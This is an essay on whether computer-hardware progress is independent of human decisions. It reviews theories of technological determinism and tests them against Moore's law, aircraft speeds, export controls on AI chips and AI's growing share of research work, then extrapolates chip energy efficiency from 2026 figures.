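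The intervals between doublings would also have to keep shrinking. Davidson and colleagues point out that automation speeds up progress at first even when the loop is too weak to sustain the speed-up. If the doubling time of energy efficiency fell from two years to one and stayed there, AI would have made research faster, but progress would not be accelerating. At least three successive doublings, each faster than the last, would be reasonable evidence of acceleration. Price-performance is a poor measure here because it jumps whenever buyers move to a new generation of chips.

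If AI were speeding up chip production, factories would take less time and fewer workers to build, and supply would catch up quickly when demand jumped. There was little sign of this in 2026. Memory makers could not meet demand at prices near the old ones, and ASML expected shortages for two more years. Because of the delays in both loops, even a strong effect from the AI systems of 2026 might not appear in finished chips until 2028 or later.

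## What it means for technology to be independent of human direction

A forecaster who calls a hardware trend independent of human direction may mean that computers would improve without people doing the work if AI systems took over chip research and production. Others mean that no government could stop the trend, a claim that needs different evidence.

*Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, traces the belief that technology "follows its own course, independent of human direction" through two centuries of writing. Winner thought the belief bizarre on its face, but found it in the work of physicists, economists and novelists. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered it as a partial excuse for Nazi crimes.

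### Four meanings

Applied to hardware, the phrase covers at least four claims.

1. Replaceability: no single person, firm or state can stop the trend. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild invented the integrated circuit independently within months of each other, so the loss of either would have cost little time. A trend that ends when one participant quits would count against the claim. Moon landings ended in 1972 because the United States stopped paying for them, and no other country took over.
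2. Insensitivity to choices: the trend would come out much the same under any realistic set of choices, including choices that many people make together. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the example of Germany and Japan, whose economies returned to their pre-war growth paths after the Second World War. A change in budgets, laws or demand that permanently altered the growth rate would count against this claim.
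3. Internal order: each step makes the next one available and attractive. Steam-powered mills came after hand-mills because they required better metalworking. If separate societies reached the same inventions in very different orders, the claim would be in trouble.
4. Automation: machines do the research and production without people. Aristotle imagined a shuttle that could weave by itself, and the Japanese company FANUC has a factory where robots build other robots for weeks without staff. The claim fails wherever the work has to wait for a person to design, repair or approve something.

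None of these claims implies the others. A fully automated chip industry might still have a single owner who could switch it off, and people could stop partway through a series of inventions even if its order is fixed.

### Which meaning an extrapolation needs

The formula for when technology will reach a physical limit has no term for people's decisions, so it works only if those decisions have little effect on the doubling time. A forecaster could instead predict the decisions, for example that companies will keep raising their research budgets, but for the most distant limits that prediction would have to hold for more than two centuries.

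If human decisions affect the trend even moderately, the predicted date is unreliable, because lengthening the doubling time from two years to three delays Lloyd's ultimate laptop by more than a century.

Replaceability is much easier to demonstrate than insensitivity, and people often mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second. Winner recounts that after the bombing of Hiroshima, the physicist Werner Heisenberg said Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have discovered uranium fission a few years later if Otto Hahn had not. That is plausible, but it only compares a world with Hahn to a world without him in which everyone else carried on as before.

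Similarly, most of the companies that made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s have stopped, yet transistor density kept rising. Customers and engineers moved to the remaining companies, so the total effort did not shrink in proportion to the number of companies.

Suppose ten equal companies do all the research, and the growth rate of density is proportional to the number of researchers. If one company closes and the others hire its staff, growth continues at the same rate, so no company can stop the trend alone. If all ten halve their research staff, the growth rate halves, and the doubling time rises from two years to four. Over twenty years, density would then increase 32-fold instead of about 1,000-fold.

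Some parts of the industry may not even be replaceable. If ASML closed, finer chips would be delayed until someone else learned to build its extreme ultraviolet machines.

A straight line on a logarithmic plot does not show that technological progress is insensitive to human decisions. Winner criticised writers who describe technology as a form of biological evolution, because they choose categories that leave out human decisions and then conclude that humans hardly matter. A plot of transistor counts against time can lead to the same mistake, because it leaves out the growth in research effort.

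### Ellul's geometric progression

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the best-known account of technology as a self-directing force. He wrote about "technique", meaning efficient methods of every kind, including machines and ways of organising people. Each new technique makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine made the car and the submarine possible. Ellul thought almost anyone with up-to-date training could then take the next step, so individual inventors no longer mattered much.

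Winner shows that this argument depends on three conditions. People everywhere must want new techniques, organised groups must exist to develop them, and there must be a stock of existing techniques to combine. If all three hold, rapid growth follows.

The first condition has not always held. Ellul described the ancient Greeks' rejection of technique as "a deliberate, positive activity", and he told his American readers that events would go as he described only if people failed to assert themselves. His position is therefore less fatalistic than its reputation suggests, and it doesn't support the view that growth would be the same whatever people chose.

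Ellul claimed that technical progress follows a geometric progression, which sounds like Moore's law. But Winner points out that Ellul applied this only to all techniques taken together. Ellul wrote that any single technique seems to run into barriers, and a forecaster extrapolating the density of silicon transistors is dealing with a single technique.

The idea of combination does not produce a steady rate even for the whole stock. Suppose there are N techniques.

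- If each technique leads to a fixed number of new ones per year, N grows exponentially.
- If new techniques come from pairs of old ones, the number of possible pairs is N(N − 1)/2. Doubling N roughly quadruples the yearly additions, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.
- If most pairs turn out to be useless, growth may slow down instead.

Nothing in Ellul's argument favours the first case over the other two.

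An earlier writer, the American historian Henry Adams, did commit himself to a number. He believed in a law of acceleration "definite and constant as any law of mechanics". His evidence was that the useful power obtained from the world's coal had doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900, a 64-fold increase. Adams estimated that a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power at the end of that period as at the start, so the tonnage of coal used grew about 16- to 21-fold.

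Adams had 60 years of data, about as much as we now have for Moore's law. Since 1900 the world's coal output has grown only about elevenfold, doubling roughly every 35 years. Winner objects that Adams should have looked at America's growing population, its new industrial cities and the closing of the western frontier. Causes like these can sustain exponential growth for decades and then weaken, and a forecaster can't predict the weakening from the growth curve alone.

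### An order without a timetable

The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that technology has an internal order. He believed that societies that develop industrial technology have to pass through much the same stages, from the hand-mill to steam, electricity and nuclear power. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that technology seldom leaps ahead, and that scientists can predict its general direction decades in advance.

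He explained the order by saying that people can build only what the knowledge of their time allows, and only if they have the skill and industry to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine required large iron cylinders bored accurately enough for a piston to fit. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton still struggled with that fit in the eighteenth century.

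The transistor has a similar history. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent in 1925 for a device that worked like the field-effect transistors in today's chips. Engineers could not make a practical one from silicon until around 1960, after they learned to grow a clean insulating layer on the silicon's surface. These steps probably had to come in this order, but nobody in 1925 could have used that to predict the 35-year wait.

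Heilbroner denied that anyone could draw up "future timetables of technical discovery". For successive doublings to follow a fixed order, each only has to come later than the one before. A constant doubling time also requires the intervals between them to be equal, which evidence about their order cannot establish.

He was also cautious about the order itself. He knew of no empirical studies of it and warned that it is easy to assume that what happened had to happen. The Inca, for instance, ran a large empire with paved roads and suspension bridges but no iron tools or wheeled vehicles, so any common sequence must be fairly loose.

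Heilbroner thought society influences which technologies advance. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts began in France and then appeared in England, but did not become established in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He concluded that technology seems autonomous mainly in market economies that have unleashed technical change but not yet built institutions to control it. If he was right, technology's apparent independence belongs to a historical period, and could end well before a trend that needs two more centuries reaches its physical limits.

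### Momentum and the reply from design

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between determinism and free choice. In his account, people can shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young. As it grows, it acquires trained staff, expensive equipment and organisations that depend on it, which make it harder to change. Hughes called this technological momentum.

Chip making has plenty of momentum, but that momentum is a much better explanation for why output does not collapse than for why performance keeps doubling. Engineers have spent their careers on silicon, programmers have written software for existing processors, and a finished factory is worth running for as long as its chips sell. But the money already spent on a factory is a reason to keep making the present generation of chips. The next generation needs new machines and usually a new factory, so companies have to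 decide again whether to pay.

Social constructivists, who study how particular technologies came about, reject the idea that technology has a course of its own. They examine what engineers, buyers and officials wanted, which designs competed, and why one of them won. Early bicycles, for example, came in many forms, and their makers disagreed about what a bicycle was for. On this view, both the design of a technology and its rate of improvement reflect social choices. A constructivist would add that chip makers treated Moore's law as a target.

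The constructivists have a good case about individual measures. The recent slowdown in 32-bit speed, for instance, reflected what AI developers wanted to buy, so a forecaster who extrapolated that measure was unknowingly making an assumption about customers.

Their case is weaker for the broad direction of technology. Detailed histories can show that a processor might have been designed differently, but not that competing firms might all have lost interest in faster processors.

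### Dafoe's typology

In his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe tried to reconcile the two sides. He treated determinism as a family of claims that give more weight to technology's autonomy, its power to shape society, or both. He went through the main ones in the interview with 80,000 Hours.

| Type of claim | What it asserts | Example | Consequence for a hardware trend |
|---|---|---|---|
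| Technological politics | People build their political aims into technology | Straight boulevards in Paris, which helped cavalry reach riots | Somebody chose the design |
| Technological momentum | Established systems are hard to change | American cities built around cars | Existing production tends to continue |
| Unintended consequences | Nobody foresees the effects, so society drifts | Farming, which probably worsened the typical person's health | The trend may change without anyone deciding to change it |
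| Military–economic adaptation | Competition removes groups that decline useful technology | Japan after 1853 | The general direction persists, at a pace that depends on competition |

Only the last of these explains how a trend could keep its direction when many of the people involved would prefer another.

### How competition can make choices look like fate

Defenders of human choice say that technology merely opens a door, but Dafoe argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

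1. A new technology appears, and each group is free to adopt it or ignore it.
2. Every group needs resources to maintain its way of life and to spread it.
3. A group that adopts the technology gains an economic or military advantage.
4. Its rivals copy it, or gradually lose resources, territory or customers to it.
5. After enough time, nearly all the remaining groups use the technology.

People make decisions at every step, but the outcome hardly depends on what any one group wanted. Dafoe ranks this selection above local influences such as culture and psychology, though these can prevail for a while. In his thesis he ranked the natural environment higher still, because a society can win its wars and still exhaust its land.

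Selection can influence groups even if none of them fail, because they can anticipate the result, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. For example, a company may buy new machines because it expects its competitors to do so.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, the government brought gunmaking under central control and largely gave up firearms. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successors began importing Western industry as fast as they could.

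The story is a little oversimplified, because Japanese gunsmiths kept making some matchlock guns throughout the period. It is still good evidence that a country cannot ignore useful weapons forever. But Japan held out for more than two centuries, helped by the sea around it, until a foreign government chose to send a fleet, so the story is poor evidence that adoption follows a fixed schedule.

Britain's electricity supply is a milder example, which Dafoe takes from Hughes. Britain long kept small, local power systems, which suited its tradition of local government but were costly. Parliament voted for a national grid in 1926, after the First World War exposed the cost of the old system, although Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the small systems lasted until the Second World War. On either account, a political preference survived for decades before war and cost overcame it.

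### Why determinism fits large scales better

Dafoe observes that scholars who study individual decisions usually reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study centuries and whole civilisations lean towards determinism. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some see wind making ripples, others see stones making waves, and a third group notices that the water level follows the Moon. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss the tides just because they cannot see the Moon's pull in any single wave.

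Selection can be hard to notice over short periods. Suppose 1% of people live in states that use a new technology, and the populations of these states grow 3% a year faster than the rest. After ten years, their share of the population is still below 1.4%, and a historian of that decade would reasonably attribute events to personalities and ideas. After a little over 300 years, their share is 99%.

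The pace depends on how strong the competition is. If the advantage were 10% a year instead of 3%, the same change would take less than a century. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks it still matters. His mechanism therefore predicts the direction of change over long periods, but not its speed.

The argument from competition also fails if no rival would overtake a group that holds back. That could happen if all the leading states agreed to limit a technology and could check that the others complied, or if one producer had no competitors. Competition also rewards whatever helps a group win, which may not be the measure a forecaster has plotted. Chipmakers, for example, stopped focusing on clock speed once several slower cores gave better performance.

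### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the technological completion conjecture.

Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How people pour the sand determines where the piles form and how quickly they rise, but the box fills up if they keep pouring. Even if nobody funds a particular line of research, progress elsewhere may eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

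The conjecture assumes that research continues, so it implies nothing about what people would achieve if a catastrophe, a permanent ban or a loss of interest ended it. Bostrom also names two ways the conjecture could be false even if research continues. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop one that is within their reach. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, which physics permits, is a good candidate for a technology that is too difficult to develop.

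Bostrom's conjecture is about what people eventually reach, so it is compatible with any finite delay. By the figures from Bloom and colleagues, the wait for the ultimate laptop is 233 years if research effort keeps rising fast enough to hold the doubling time at two years. If effort stays constant, each doubling takes 14% longer than the one before, and the wait is about 80 million years.

Bostrom says his view of technology is consistent with a rerun of history in which the Industrial Revolution came at a very different time, or in which there was only a slow trickle of invention.

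### What a constant doubling time would require

On the same figures, research effort has to grow by about 7% a year to keep the doubling time at two years. Anyone who argues that the trend is steady and independent of human choices would have to explain why effort must grow at that rate whatever people decide. Ellul, Heilbroner, Hughes and Bostrom do not explain this.

Competition comes closest to making technological progress independent of human direction. Suppose every chip company has to spend a fixed share of its sales on research to keep up with its rivals. If sales grow 7% a year faster than researchers' wages, research effort also grows 7% a year, and the doubling time stays constant. But sales growth depends on customers, who can decide to buy less. Competition is therefore a reason to expect a steady trend only while demand grows steadily.

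Automating chip research would not guarantee a steady rate of progress either. In the simple model of AI-run research, the doubling time would stay constant only if each doubling of computing power raised research effort by exactly 14%.

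## Testing whether human decisions change the trend

If human decisions don't affect a hardware trend, its slope should stay the same when companies change their targets, governments change the rules or customers lose interest. All of these have happened, in computing and elsewhere. The most informative cases are those where a decision changed how much effort went into the technology, because a trend can continue through political upheaval if the engineers keep working.

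### Moore's law as a target

If the trend did not depend on human decisions, publishing a schedule for it would make no difference. The chip industry had one for more than twenty years. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip makers, brought together engineers from companies, universities and government to plan the next 15 years. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan later joined, and the last international edition came out in 2016.

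The roadmap worked as follows:

1. Its authors assumed that the industry would keep to Moore's law. They worked out what dimensions each generation of chips would need and gave each generation a year.
2. Working groups divided the requirements by subject, such as printing, wiring and packaging. A chemicals company could therefore learn what its materials had to do, and by when, years before anyone ordered them.
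3. Tables marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory, so companies and funding agencies could see where research was most urgent.

Falling behind was costly because a new generation of chips needed new lenses, chemicals and measuring tools at the same time. A late supplier could lose a whole generation of sales, and a late chip maker had to sell older chips against cheaper and better ones. Misa (2019) writes in *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)* that companies all aimed exactly where their peers were aiming.

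Companies have deliberately changed the pace. Kevin Kelly's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium, 2009) collects several examples. Moore recalled that once the industry noticed it was producing a new generation every three years, companies moved to two years to get ahead of their competitors. "We changed the slope," he said. IBM did the same with hard disks in 1990, when smaller rivals were improving faster.

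| Trend | Change | Ten-year gain at the old rate | Ten-year gain at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, if each generation doubles it | A generation every 2 years instead of 3 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| Hard disk density | IBM's target rose from about 25% a year to 60% | 9-fold | 110-fold |
| Cost of sending data | US deregulation around 1993; the cost halved every 12 months instead of every 79 | 2.9-fold | 1,000-fold |

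New technology also contributed. IBM introduced a more sensitive type of disk-reading head in the early 1990s, and telephone companies learned to send many colours of light down one optical fibre. More money or competition might have achieved much less without technology that was ready to develop. Even so, Mark Kryder, then chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, told Kelly he thought doubling the growth rate of disk density would take less than double the research budget.

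### MacKenzie's self-fulfilling prophecy

In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that a steady pattern of technical change lasts partly because technologists believe it will. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the supercomputer business broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. Designers used such estimates to judge how fast their next machine had to be to compete.

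The designer of the ETA10, a 1980s supercomputer, explained the procedure to MacKenzie. He decided the machine had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him to expect components about four times as fast, so he used several processors in parallel to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

MacKenzie found that supercomputer designers aimed for less speed than the available technology allowed, because a more ambitious design was more likely to fail and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. If speed had followed a course of its own, they would have built the fastest machine they could. Designers instead treated the shared estimate as a limit as well as a target, which helps to explain why the trend was so regular.

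A trend that people dislike can also continue because they believe it cannot be stopped. MacKenzie gives the example of nuclear missile accuracy. Some people thought greater accuracy was dangerous because it might tempt a country to strike first. They did not oppose it because they assumed that no treaty could stop it, and their lack of opposition helped to make it possible.

MacKenzie accepted that the material world affects which patterns can last, and he did not claim that every prophecy is self-fulfilling. Engineers can use a shared target to coordinate work on problems they are able to solve, but Intel's belief in 10 GHz processors could not reduce transistor leakage.

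MacKenzie also complained that nobody had published research on what determined the pace of Moore's law. Mollick (2006) took up the question in *Establishing Moore's Law* and found that the law was a changing set of laws, which the industry came to treat as one fact while competing with foreign chip makers. Moore's law therefore looks steady partly because people have restated it to fit the record.

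### Ceruzzi's challenge to historians

Most historians of technology reject determinism, and Ceruzzi (2005), in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, challenged them with Moore's law, the hardest case for their view. IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, a later post apparently also by Ceruzzi, explains why historians find the law "unnerving". If politics and culture shape technology, the upheavals of the 1960s and the decades after them should have affected the growth of chip density, but he could see no sign that they had. He had suggested that social construction might be an emperor without clothes, but added that he meant to provoke and did not believe it.

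It is a good challenge, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The upheavals on his list did not stop chip companies from hiring, and research effort kept rising throughout. Large disturbances also look small on a logarithmic graph. On a graph that covers 25 doublings, a two-year halt would lower the line by one doubling, or 4% of the graph's height.

Politics also affected the industry from the beginning, so its influence would not appear as a sudden bend in the trend. In 1962 the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit sold, mainly for missiles and the space programme. Those orders paid for the early factories where manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply. Without the Cold War, the curve might have had the same shape but started years later.

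### Curves that began before anyone coordinated them

Kelly tested whether the trends were self-fulfilling prophecies by looking at when growth began. If belief in a curve causes the growth, it should start after someone publishes the curve. The density of magnetic disks started growing exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article and about 50 years before anyone named the trend after Kryder. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers replied that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall in cost. Kurzweil's curve for computing also begins long before Moore's law.

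This evidence rules out belief in the curve as the main cause of exponential growth. Decisions may still matter, because a company can set a steady pace without an industry roadmap. IBM owned the key patents on hard disks and kept density growing at about 25% a year for 35 years, a rate that let it maintain high profit margins.

Product development schedules may also explain Kelly's doubling times. The technologies on his list doubled in performance every 8 to 30 months. Kryder suggested that a company needs one or two years to design, test and sell an improved product, and that almost any engineer can deliver a twofold improvement in that time but very few can deliver a fivefold one. But engineers in many fields work to similar schedules without producing exponential growth, as Kelly points out, so the technology must also have room to improve.

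Later evidence has weakened another of Kelly's arguments. He wrote in 2009 that solar cells were not getting cheaper exponentially, although investors would have loved to believe they were, and concluded that belief could not create such a trend. Nagy and colleagues later found that an exponential curve described solar costs reasonably well. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 90% since 2009, after Germany subsidised buyers and China supported manufacturers.

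Kelly concluded that the direction of Moore's law is inevitable but its doubling time depends on the economy, including the supply of engineers and money. He guessed that a world under Soviet-style government would still have improved its chips exponentially, but more slowly. The Soviet Union's record is not a good test of this guess, because the country copied many Western designs. A forecaster who accepts Kelly's conclusion can no longer assume the constant doubling time needed to predict a date.

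### Misa's thirty-year law

Misa treats Moore's law as a historical episode that lasted from 1975 to 2005. In those years chips went from about 2,000 transistors to 600 million, and the law guided both a technical revolution and the reorganisation of an industry. He calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy supported by cooperation between firms and synchronised research, first on a national and then on an international scale. (His figures imply a doubling every 20 months, slightly slower than the 18 months he gives.)

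If cooperation caused the pace of growth, growth should have sped up when cooperation began and slowed when it ended. The dates fit only loosely. The American roadmap began 17 years into Misa's period, although some companies had cooperated before, notably in a Japanese government programme of the late 1970s. The international roadmap continued for 11 years after 2005, although clock speeds had stopped rising. Growth stopped when engineers could no longer lower the supply voltage, which was a physical problem.

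Misa's account therefore explains how companies kept closely to one schedule better than it explains why the schedule was possible or why it ended. It still gives forecasters a good reason not to treat the pace of those thirty years as a natural constant. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* takes a position between Misa's and Kelly's that fits the record better than either. It compares Moore's law to an economic law and says that materials limit how fast people can learn to shrink circuits, while customer demand and announcements by influential people also affect the pace.

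### Aircraft speed

In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed records of aircraft to help decide which planes to fund. Kelly, citing a book by Damien Broderick, reports that the curve pointed to orbital speed within four years and a trip to the Moon soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in 1957 and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, decades earlier than even space enthusiasts had expected.

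If growth is exponential, the speeds Kelly quotes put orbital speed much later than 1957. Aircraft went from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, doubling every 11 years. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, another 4.5 doublings, so the trend would have reached it around 2003. Starting from the Wright brothers' first flight, at 6.8 km/h, still gives 1983. To reach orbital speed by 1957, the Air Force's curve must have steepened over time or included rockets. The United States and the Soviet Union were both paying for rockets for military reasons at the time, so the accuracy of the predicted date is poor evidence that the trend didn't depend on their decisions to do so.

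Aircraft speeds depend on human choices, because otherwise they would have kept rising after the 1950s. Airliners cruised at about 330 km/h in the mid-1930s and 970 km/h in the late 1950s, but most cruise at around 900 km/h in 2026. If their speed had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would now fly at about 26,000 km/h.

Several decisions kept most airliners below the speed of sound. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after a dispute over cost, noise and pollution. In 1973 the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out many routes where airlines might have sold faster flights. The price of oil then rose fourfold within months, and most of the airlines interested in Concorde dropped their plans to buy it. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. After a fatal crash in 2000 and a slump in air travel, British Airways and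 Air France decided that the aircraft no longer covered its costs and retired it in 2003.

Carl Anderson, an IBM engineer whom Kelly quotes, said that the exponential growth in aircraft performance ended at the speed of sound. Drag rises sharply near that speed, which makes faster flight expensive, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large ordinary airliner. But Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, so the limit was what passengers and governments would pay, not what was physically possible. Governments can also reverse their decisions, as when President Trump ordered regulators in June 2025 to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land.

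For decades, smaller transistors were also cheaper, faster and more efficient, so chip manufacturers had little reason to stop shrinking them. Faster aeroplanes, by contrast, cost more to build and run. Chips' advantage over aircraft is now much smaller because new factories and machines cost so much.

Customers can also end a trend when costs haven't risen much. Kelly describes how the number of pixels in digital cameras grew exponentially for about a decade. A trend independent of human decisions would have continued, but buyers decided they had enough pixels and started to care about speed and performance in low light, and manufacturers followed them. Camera sensors are made of silicon, like processors, and engineers could have kept adding pixels after most customers stopped wanting more.

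### Export controls as a current test

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. If such decisions did not affect the growth of computing power, Chinese companies would have found substitutes and kept up with the rest of the world.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat the equipment could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the data centre had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, with the combined computing power of 81,000 NVIDIA H100s.

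Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which would put its share between roughly 3% and 12%, before accounting for any uncertainty about Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

One site is a crude measure of a country's computing power, because companies can spread their chips over many buildings, but national figures show the same pattern. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as NVIDIA and attribute much of its difficulty to the controls.

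The controls cannot account for the whole gap, because Chinese chip makers were behind before 2022 and American companies have spent far more on data centres. Estimating what a change in policy would do is a better way to judge the controls' effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that exporting three million NVIDIA H200s to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those chips would equal about 37 Horingers. A single licensing decision could therefore bring China's supply forward by two years or more.

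Individual Chinese chips have nevertheless kept improving. Their memory bandwidth grew about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, fast enough to narrow the gap with Western chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Further progress will be harder. Epoch AI expects China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory to ease by 2028, but also expects NVIDIA's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold because Huawei has to use older manufacturing processes.

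The effect on the world's total AI computing power is much smaller. Suppose that without the controls China would have had 30% of the total instead of 10%, and that its extra chips would not have reduced sales elsewhere. The total would then have been about 29% higher. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, it grows by that much in two and a half months. The true effect is probably smaller, because when chips are scarce, those that China can't buy go to other customers.

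There is no visible break in the leading companies' technology either. The price-performance of AI chips has kept growing since 2023, and the slowdown in transistor density began well before the controls. In the longer run, NVIDIA may lose revenue that would have paid for research, or Chinese companies may develop something new because they had to. So far the controls are good evidence that a government can change the trend in one country. They provide little evidence about the world frontier, because the American government has been trying to keep it ahead of China's, not to slow it down. Testing whether a government can change the trend at the frontier would require limits on all the leading chip makers.

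### How much of the work AI already does

Technology could also become literally independent, with machines doing the research and production. The work should then continue without waiting for people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of the few measurements of this in September 2026. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models.

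Soni (2026) adds in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time. Anthropic screened each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions in the month, that comes to over 20,000 blocked actions.

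The share of work led by AI is increasing very fast, but this does not show that the trend is independent of human decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the company would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of AI development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. The figures also describe research on AI models, which is mostly software work, so they do not show that AI leads a quarter of the work on transistors or memory.

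AI has contributed to chip design for several years, on narrower tasks:

- Google reported in 2021 that a machine-learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and later used it on several generations of its TPUs. Other researchers, including Igor Markov, the author of the survey of computing limits, disputed the claim that it beat conventional software.
- NVIDIA said in 2022 that its H100 contained nearly 13,000 copies of arithmetic circuits designed by AI.
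- In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying matrices. Google planned to use the change in a future TPU.

In each of these three cases, engineers chose the problem, defined what counted as a better design and checked the result before manufacture. Chip design would be independent of people only if a company could send a design to the factory without any engineer's approval, and none of the examples comes close to that. They predate the AI agents of 2026, which can probably do a larger share of the work, but people would still make the main decisions about production even with better design software.

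The largest of these decisions is how much to spend. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, and company boards, lenders and shareholders can refuse to provide it. Chip makers have to decide years in advance whether to build a factory and which machines to put in it. They sometimes decline an improvement that already works, as TSMC did when it chose to wait until ASML's newest machines were cheaper to use.

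Governments decide whether chips may cross a border, whether a site gets land and electricity, and whether a finished building may open. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes some of these steps at one site. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first building was operating by June 2025. Another building had its completion papers accepted around September 2026 but was not expected to run until December. New buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation, which is about the doubling time in Moore's law.

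## A complete extrapolation from 2026 figures

NVIDIA's Rubin provides the starting values for forecasts of energy efficiency and memory. Each forecast also needs a doubling time and a limit in the same unit as its starting value. The dates below count from December 2026.

### The starting value for energy efficiency

NVIDIA states that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubins, which together perform 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. Dividing by 10^8 watts gives 7 × 10^12 operations per joule. The 8-bit format suits this forecast because Forethought's estimate of the Landauer limit assumes 8-bit numbers.

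The figure looks slightly high. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives an unofficial power rating of 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rating, 40,000 chips would draw 92 megawatts and leave only 8 for processors, networking and cooling, so NVIDIA probably assumes that the chips rarely all peak at once. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company expects better power management to let the same power supply run up to 40% more chips.

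The choice of power figure hardly affects the date. The chip's own rating gives 7.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, and the 3.2 kilowatts per accelerator in the MLPerf benchmark gives 5.5 × 10^12. The difference is half a doubling, which shifts the date by a little over a year.

### Choosing the doubling time

Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 2 years for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives 3 years for 32-bit arithmetic, with a range of 2.7 to 3.3.

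Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives efficiency growth of roughly 40% a year and a doubling time of about 2.7 years in the same sentence. These don't match, because efficiency growing 40% a year would double every 2.1 years, while a 2.7-year doubling time implies growth of only 29% a year. Over 20 years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 840 and the second by about 170.

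The H100 of 2022 performs 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 2.8 × 10^12 operations per joule. Rubin, about four years later, performs 7.6 × 10^12 per joule, which is 2.7 times as many and implies that operations per joule double every 2.8 years. Both figures are for the chip alone.

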